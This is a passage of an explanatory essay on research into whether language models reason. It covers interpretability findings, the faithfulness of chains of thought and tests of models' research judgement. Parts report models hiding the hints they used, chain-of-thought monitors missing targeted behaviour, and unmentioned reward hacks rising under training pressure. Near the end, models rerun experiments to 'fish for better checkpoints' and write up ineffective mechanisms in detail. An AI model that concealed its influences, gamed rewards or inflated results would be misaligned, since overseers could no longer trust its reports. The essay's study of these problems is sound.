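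The same thing happened with questions. When steering changed a model's answer from "eye" to "heart", the model also became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. Maar and colleagues found some planning even in models with one billion parameters, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. This planning is modest, though, since preparing for a word a few tokens away is much easier than working out 255 moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

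Gurnee and colleagues looked for hidden steps in larger Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they estimated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to say that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This let them read words that the model had in effect prepared but not written. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they could read "spider". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements on 50 two-step questions gave the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

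Replacing the representation of "spider" took effect noticeably earlier in the network than replacing the answer, "8", directly. This suggests that the representation of "spider" does not simply contain some of the answer, because then both replacements should take effect at the same depth. The order was similar in arithmetic. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 came to the top of the readings first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers.

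### Steps that ignore the content

These results show that models go through intermediate steps, but each step could still be the recall of a stored fact. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't help a model reason about salmon and sparrows. By Shea's standard, abstract reasoning needs a step that works the same way whatever its inputs are about.

The clearest example comes from the small transformer, mentioned earlier, that traces variables through programs. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained it on 17-line programs in which many lines were irrelevant to the answer. Early in training, the model just guessed numbers. It then learned a shortcut that favoured variables near the start of the program. Finally, it developed a general mechanism in which attention heads (the parts of a transformer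 that move information between tokens) pass a value along the chain of assignments. The researchers changed the model's activations and confirmed that it uses this mechanism whatever the variable names and numbers.

Yukang Yang and colleagues found something comparable in language models trained on ordinary text (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave the models patterns of arbitrary tokens to complete. For the pattern ABA, a prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", "cloud pen cloud" and then "shoe tree", which the model should complete with "shoe". The researchers identified three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers replace each word with its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use these roles, rather than the words themselves, to work out which role comes next. Heads in the later layers find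 the word that has that role in the current example. The researchers supported this account by moving activations between prompts and by disabling the heads.

Lindsey and colleagues' work on translation supports the same conclusion. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it used many of the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was writing. They could also replace the features for "small" with those for "hot" without changing the request for an opposite. So the network represents the operation separately from the word it applies to, much as a program does. This may be related to the internal groupings of puzzles by operation that Mondorf and colleagues found.

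### Bags of heuristics

Later work on Othello-GPT suggests that it works out the state of the board in a less orderly way than it first seemed. Millière and Buckner report that the network seems to combine many local and sometimes conflicting rules, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but when it is wrong, other neurons have to correct it. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

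Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network works like this. They tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, and this worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, about ten times as often as when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore matter for their own patterns, but in most cases the network could still partly recognise the move, so it must have other ways to do this. Singh and colleagues mention one, a set of circuits that track which discs have changed sides and don't follow simple local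 rules.

The network's design helps explain this patchwork. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time in a single run. It also can't output the board to keep track of it, because it outputs only moves. An ordinary program could apply one rule to each square in turn, but the network needs separate neurons to check different squares at once. Under these constraints, a large collection of local rules may be close to the best solution available, and it still produces a board that the rest of the network relies on.

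Large models do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several open-weight models relied mostly on a small share of their neurons for arithmetic. Each of these neurons followed a simple rule, such as responding when the answer lies in a certain range or when one of the numbers is even. No single rule gives the answer, but for 226 − 68, each rule that applies adds to the score of 158, and together they raise it above the scores of other numbers. The researchers concluded that the models neither memorise the answers nor use a proper algorithm.

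Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum (near 92) with an exact last digit (5, because 6 + 9 = 15), which gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model also uses its feature for adding 6 and 9 in tasks that aren't written as sums. The feature is active when the model predicts the end time of a measurement in a table of astronomical observations. It also helps the model predict the year in an academic citation, which can be found by adding the journal's volume number to the year before its first issue. In one citation, replacing the feature with one that adds 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

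Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) why incoherent rules can be a problem. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always suggested legal turns, but they often treated two routes to the same junction differently, even when the destination was the same and the same turns should have been possible afterwards. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it contained many streets that don't exist. Closing 1 per cent of streets, which forced detours, reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

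Near-perfect predictions on ordinary journeys therefore didn't show that the models had a coherent map. But in the same study, a model trained on random Othello games did well on the tests of coherence, while one trained on expert games did badly. Random games include strange positions that experts avoid, so a model trained on them probably benefits less from rules that only work in common cases.

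### From small models to large ones

Small models are easier to study, and researchers can control exactly what data the models learn from. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Othello-GPT and the variable-tracking model show that next-token training can produce a world model or a general procedure. They aren't evidence that a large model has the same mechanism for a given task, because ordinary text offers many more shortcuts than random games or made-up programs do.

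*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that the models represent the board internally. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular network, but testing larger networks on Othello does little to show whether it holds beyond that game.

Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more useful here and suggests that general representations become stronger with size. Planning was stronger in Maar and colleagues' larger models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model. But Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma2 9B plans rhymes and answers with different attention heads, which suggests it has several specific planning mechanisms instead of one general one.

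Gurnee and colleagues' results for Claude are similarly mixed. They replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations and asked for the country's capital, language or continent. If all three answers depend on the same representation of the country, a single replacement should change them all, and in this example it did. But across 16 such questions about countries, animals, months and numbers, the replacement gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers made the change twice as strong. It worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. This may mean that the model handles small numbers in some other way, or only that the method is bad at finding its representations of them.

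In another test, the researchers removed the most active of these word-like representations throughout much of Sonnet 4.5. At the strongest setting, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So even a large commercial model has a shared system for flexible inference alongside many pathways that work largely without it. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and its successors may be organized differently.

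### How both can exist in one network

A transformer can contain both a general mechanism and a shortcut for the same task because different parts of the network can support different answers at the same time. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, and the network turns the final total into a score for every possible next token. Training has no separate step that removes a shortcut once the network has learned something better. A shortcut that usually agrees with the general mechanism does little harm and may even make the right answer more certain.

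In a 2025 study of how models complete syllogisms, Geonhee Kim and colleagues found that logical reasoning can conflict with learned knowledge. Given "all A are B" and "all B are C", a model should complete "therefore, all A are" with C. The researchers identified a circuit that does this by suppressing B, the term that appears in both premises, which leaves C as the likelier answer. The circuit works whatever the terms are, but other attention heads contribute what the model has learned about the world, and they can outweigh the circuit when the valid conclusion is false.

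To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the circuit adds 2 to the score of the valid answer, there is only one other candidate, and nothing else affects either score. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and rescaling, so the valid answer gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. If world knowledge then adds 3 to the other answer's score, the valid answer falls to e²/(e² + e³), or about 27 per cent. The model now usually gives the wrong answer, even though the circuit still adds 2 to the valid answer's score.

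This would explain why GPT-4 did worse at logic problems when the premises contradicted common sense, yet still got most of them right. It also means that problems on which the rule and the shortcut give different answers only show which of the two is stronger. Extra training can change the balance between them without teaching the model a new rule, which may be partly why post-training improves reasoning so much.

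## Does the written chain of thought produce the answer?

Most of the circuits that researchers have traced produce an answer at once, but a reasoning model may write for pages before it answers. Researchers broadly agree that this improves accuracy. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, call the gain "beyond dispute", although they object to calling the text reasoning.

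Reading a chain of thought as a record of how the model got its answer assumes three things. The first is that the answer depends on the text, and not just on the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens. The second is that the text helps because of what it means. The third is that the text is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer. Some of these can be true when others are false. For example, a student may need her written work to finish an exam question, even if it leaves out that she copied the formula from her neighbour.

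### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether extra computation can help without any meaningful text. They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first position and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second.

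With 12 strings of three digits each, the model was right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately. With a long row of dots between the question and the answer, it was right 100 per cent of the time. On a simpler puzzle about pairs, it scored 93.6 per cent with dots, 95.1 per cent with written steps and 78.7 per cent with neither.

The dots help because the network can use each one to do a different part of the work in parallel, such as adding one pair of strings and looking for a third that completes the sum. But a dot, unlike a written result, carries nothing back to the first layer, so adding dots doesn't let a transformer do more steps one after another. Dots wouldn't help it follow a ball under five cups through a very long list of swaps, for example.

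The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had written steps that could be done in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, or on written steps that depended on earlier results, the dots gave it almost no advantage. Most written reasoning consists of dependent steps, and commercial models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots.

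Some larger models have since become able to benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. The gain was much smaller, from 21 to 24 per cent, when DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

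Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate results from the activations at the dots. In the addition task, the first number appeared early in the row, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. To check whether the model used such results, they copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. In a task with one fact to recall, the answer to the first question typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and in 13 per cent of trials it became the model's answer.

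They also compared dots with written steps on the equations. With dots, DeepSeek's computation looked like its usual single pass, spread over more positions. When the model wrote out the solution, each value appeared in the activations just before it was written. So dots can replace meaningful text on some problems, but the model seems to solve a problem differently when it writes the steps.

### Training on the wrong traces

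In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested what happens when the text has a meaning but the wrong one. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm solved it, and the resulting path.

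A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace lists each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with, along with these numbers. A program can therefore check whether a trace written by a model is a valid search, but checking pages of ordinary English this way is practically impossible.

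The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with another maze's trace. The table shows the percentage of new mazes the models solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
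| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search for the maze they were solving, yet they performed about as well as the other models or much better. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help because they are consistent rather than because they are correct.

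They also found that models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right path after an invalid one. Traces were valid for 97.7 per cent of correct paths in the mazes without loops and 81.1 per cent in those with random walls. The researchers argue that both figures would be 100 per cent if correct answers reliably came with valid traces. That is a very strict standard, because a trace can run to thousands of tokens and one wrong token makes it invalid, even if the path doesn't depend on that token. Small errors that add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, could also explain why the share of valid traces fell from 93.2 per cent on the easiest mazes to 51.8 per cent on the hardest.

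Errors of this kind explain the effect of reinforcement learning less well. When the researchers rewarded the random-walls model for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent, even though the mazes hadn't become longer. Rewarding only the answer, as developers often do when training reasoning models, can evidently weaken the connection between the answer and the text before it.

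Oddly, swapped traces worked better than correct ones. This may be because a model that relies on its trace also repeats the trace's mistakes, while a model that has learned to ignore the content still gets the extra computation. If so, the meaning of the traces did affect the models trained on correct ones, but it sometimes led them to wrong answers.

The maze models were small and learned a single puzzle by imitation. Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for Llama and Qwen models that had already learned ordinary language before being trained further on question answering, so the effect isn't limited to mazes. These experiments show that researchers can train a model to do without meaningful steps, but not that reasoning models normally do without them.

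### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked at chains of thought that models had written for themselves. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, used eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, mostly on maths problems. They took one sentence at a time, changed its numbers by up to 3, stopped the chain there and asked for the final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Each sentence then got a score:

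score = ½ (|Δ₁| + |Δ₀|)

Δ₁ is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and Δ₀ is the change when they are altered. The researchers called a step "decorative" if its score was 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly affected its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

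Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Such a check is harmless when the answer is already right, but when there is an error, it makes the reasoning look more careful than it is.

The percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless, though. The researchers asked for the answer straight after the altered step, so an early step can score near zero because the model is still far from a solution. Suppose the model works out that x = 7 and needs this ten steps later. Changing the 7 may barely affect an immediate guess but greatly affect the rest of the solution. Deleting "x = 7" from the finished text could also do no harm if a later step had already used it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal routes.

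The training experiment is better evidence of padding. After Nemotron3-Nano-30B was trained on 300 chains of thought with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed, it wrote an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. This model did not need about a third of what it had been writing. Even by the original scores, 40 to 70 per cent of the steps in the three larger models affected the answer.

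### Easy and hard questions

How much a model depends on its chain of thought seems to vary with the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain, the researchers used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

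On MMLU-Redux, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it, while the text still read as if the answer were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, the easier test, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

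On hard problems, much of the computation probably depends on the meaning of the written steps. Hong and colleagues found that changing a partial product often changed a model's final answer in the expected way, and a long enough serial problem requires written steps. The probe results alone don't prove that the meaning matters, since activations also change over a row of dots. On easy problems, the model may already have its answer before it writes the steps.

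### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought can be necessary and still omit something important. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models mentioned them less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But the two results may be compatible, because a hint that gives away the answer removes the need to work it out, even when the question is hard.

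*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot's 2026 replication of earlier work, supports this reading. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when using the hint required some computation. The models varied greatly, with unacknowledged use of simple hints 38 percentage points above the baseline for GPT-5.5 but only 3 points above it for GPT-OSS 120B.

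*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes cases in which the model could not have reached its answer without the chain of thought, but a monitor reading it still missed the behaviour it was meant to detect. Training can also make omissions more common. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the chain of thought, the share of reward hacks (ways of gaming the reward) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

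Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can leave something out and still be faithful. A network does many things in parallel, and any short account in English has to omit most of them. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Their argument is reasonable for minor influences, but if a hint decided the answer, a chain that presents the answer as the result of a calculation is misleading as well as incomplete.

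METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of its reasoning. This fits the evidence well, because a scratchpad can contain a partial result the model needs alongside much that it doesn't, and it needn't include where an idea came from.

### Approximate retrieval

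Kambhampati is more sceptical. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It adds text to the input that makes a correct continuation more likely, and the meaning of that text barely matters. Models improve most at code and mathematics because a program can check those answers, so developers can reward whatever text tends to precede a correct one.

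In their position paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively describe the text as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A for which

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Post-training then teaches the model to write a suitable A for itself, and nothing requires A to make sense to a person. They cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. They say its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write more readably.

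Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that researchers may find out how the text helps the model, and that parts of it may happen to match sound reasoning. But they deny that users can rely on this, and want people to check the solution instead of trusting the text. Checking the solution seems like good advice whichever theory is right.

Their argument about "aha" moments is less convincing. They say a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, because each run differs from the last only in having one more token as input. But Boppana and colleagues found that "aha" moments and changes of course occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured. The words didn't consistently coincide with the shift, so they may not mark exactly when the model changed its answer, but they do seem to reflect real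 uncertainty.

Kambhampati also argues that describing a procedure step by step is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution, so it would be strange for the model to do the harder thing first. But for long serial problems, such as the one with the cups, guessing the solution is harder. The maze results don't support retrieval as the explanation either. The models trained on swapped traces solved new mazes, including up to 95.4 per cent of a kind they hadn't trained on, so they can't have retrieved those paths from memory. "Approximate" retrieval could explain this if it included combining familiar pieces into something new, but then it would be hard to distinguish from reasoning.

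Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's May 2026 proof of an open problem had relied on outside software, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its closed reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, though users can read those of its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have a similar policy for their main models.

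This makes Bubeck's claim hard for outsiders to test. A summary can show that an argument is sound, but its writers may leave out dead ends and repetition. Checking whether changing a step would change the model's answer requires both the raw text and access to the model. Most experiments on chains of thought therefore use open-weight models, and their percentages may not apply to the best closed models.

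### What an unfaithful chain of thought implies

If a model's chain of thought is unfaithful, the text is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, even if every line is logical. The model may still have reasoned, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the sum of 36 and 59 but misdescribed how it had done so. DeepSeek V3 solved equations with rows of dots in place of written steps, and its activations contained the intermediate values.

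Nor does a faithful chain prove that a model reasoned. A model could report quite accurately that it remembered the answer from a textbook.

How much an unfaithful chain matters also depends on what we mean by reasoning. Shea's and Buckner's standards concern the steps the network carries out, so a general procedure counts whether or not the model writes it down. Boghossian's standard requires a model to treat its premises as support for its conclusion. This is harder to show without a faithful chain, which is the most obvious place to look for it. If the model reached its answer before writing the premises, the text can't show that it drew the conclusion because of them.

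## What do human experts have besides correct answers?

Before writing out an argument, an expert has to decide which problem is worth the time and which method to try first, and then notice if the method isn't working. Psychologists began studying these skills in people in the 1940s, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested language models for them.

### What a chess master sees

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, asked players of different levels to think aloud while choosing a move. In his 1946 study, grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than other strong players, but the moves they considered were better from the start. They were also much better at rebuilding a position they had seen for only a few seconds.

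William Chase and Herbert Simon looked into this in 1973. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. On the first try, the master put about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces in the right place, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master evidently didn't have a better memory for pieces in general, but saw familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Chase and Simon thought that such groups also bring good moves to mind. (Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, and that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead.)

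So much of a chess master's skill is recognition, which critics of language models tend to contrast with reasoning. But the groups of pieces a master recognizes reflect how those pieces attack and protect one another, whereas Gemini's rule in the puzzle from Beger and colleagues' study relied on the arbitrary numbers used to encode colours.

### Choosing what to try, and when to stop

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya collected heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try. Someone who is stuck can work backwards from the goal or solve a simpler related problem first. Pólya uses the second heuristic to find the diagonal of a box with sides a, b and c. The simpler problem is to find the diagonal of a rectangle. The diagonal of the base is √(a² + b²). It forms a right-angled triangle with the height c and the diagonal of the box, so the diagonal of the box is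 √(a² + b² + c²).

A heuristic doesn't guarantee a solution, so people also need to know when to stop using it. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics teaching, filmed students working on unfamiliar problems. In more than half of their attempts, they quickly picked an approach and stuck to it whether or not it was working. A mathematician working on a geometry problem also had many bad ideas, but kept checking whether each one was helping and dropped those that weren't.

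Expert judgement isn't always trustworthy, though. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly, while Daniel Kahneman had studied people who were confidently wrong. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for the available clues to predict the outcome, and the person must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares and long-range political forecasting don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

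Research falls somewhere in between. An experiment may give a result within hours, but it can take years to find out whether a line of research was worthwhile, and most researchers learn this only a few times in a career.

### Answering "what if" questions

Many philosophers distinguish understanding something from knowing facts about it, and mathematicians often distinguish a proof from an understanding of why the theorem is true. According to the summary in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), these philosophers think understanding means grasping explanatory connections. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different.

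A pendulum clock is a simple example. For small swings, the period of a pendulum of length L is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the strength of gravity. A student may know that a clock's pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth because it is a metre long. A student who understands this can also say that doubling the weight would change nothing, that a pendulum four times as long would take twice as long, and that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the period would be about 2.4 times as long. An expert also knows that the formula becomes inaccurate for wide swings, and would tell the clock's owner only to lower the weight if the clock runs fast.

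Chacón Sartori tested whether models' correct explanations and successful actions go together. The models recommended changes in two tasks, compiler optimisation and choosing the settings for a training run, and explained why the changes should work. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it described matched the measured effects. When the causes were hard to observe, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct, but when the causes were easy to observe, the explanations did better by 30 points. This 61-point swing has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 33 to 91, and comes from only two tasks. Still, it suggests that a successful action is poor evidence that a model knows why it worked, and that models can diagnose a problem correctly without acting on it successfully.

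We can test four expert abilities separately: choosing a good problem, judging an idea before there are results, knowing when a method has failed, and explaining something at the right level for the listener.

### Choosing problems

Researchers often call the first two abilities "research taste". *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' taste with that of whole research communities. The study gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with human papers published in 2026. The baseline was how well each human paper matched the other human papers. The models reached about 26 per cent of this baseline for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas. They often picked the same problems as people, but seldom the same approaches or research plans.

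A proposal can be good without matching what people publish, and the comparison favours the human papers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that January, which the models couldn't. Several of the models were also small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. To check whether the unusual proposals were overlooked opportunities, the researchers had experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The gap between AI proposals and human papers was largest for their expected chance of success and smallest for presentation.

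Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested much stronger models in political science. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics, and had each model propose 15 studies. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, again without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs only 9 per cent of the time, but nearly all the frontier models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's published work on design. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some event happens to separate otherwise similar groups.

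The graders found most of the models' questions less important than Snyder's. But the human graders, who were PhD students, didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target at all. That may go too far, since students may disagree about quality that more experienced people can recognize. Still, we can't tell from the students' grades whether the models have worse judgement or just different preferences.

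### Judging ideas in advance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a careful attempt to deal with this kind of disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. A model has to identify which proposal in each pair that researcher preferred.

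The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent by a different calculation that covers only 50 of the pairs.

A score of 60 per cent on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about that. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it used more reasoning, and it got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues think that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its prompt,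 despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. So part of the gap may come from models using the wrong criterion rather than from an inability to judge research.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Greater general ability evidently doesn't bring a model closer to these researchers' preferences.

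It is less clear that the researchers' preferences are right. Before discussion, their scores agreed with those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and the 77 per cent figure also depends on excluding small differences in score. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* points out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the researchers never found out which proposals would have worked. Kahneman and Klein would advise against trusting intuition without such feedback.

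*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. It compared models' judgements with reviewers' scores for how sound the methods were. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound, but add that human reviewers are inconsistent too.

### Running the research

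Judgement is easier to test when an experiment can show who was right. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a better method of post-training. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

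When their methods weren't working, both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. The models therefore recognised that their methods had failed, or at least that the reruns would inflate the results, but they didn't act on it, whereas a good researcher would have abandoned the method and said so. Their write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did very little.

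Models can also give up on a good method too soon. Fable 5.1, a newer model, had probably seen the human paper in training and tried its method, but abandoned it after several bad results. Even models with knowledge of the method didn't fully match its results, so some of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea rather than having it. The comparison is also demanding, because the human method came from a successful published paper, and many human teams with the same resources would presumably have found nothing as good.

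Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a success rate, but they show that being able to run experiments isn't enough to do open-ended research.

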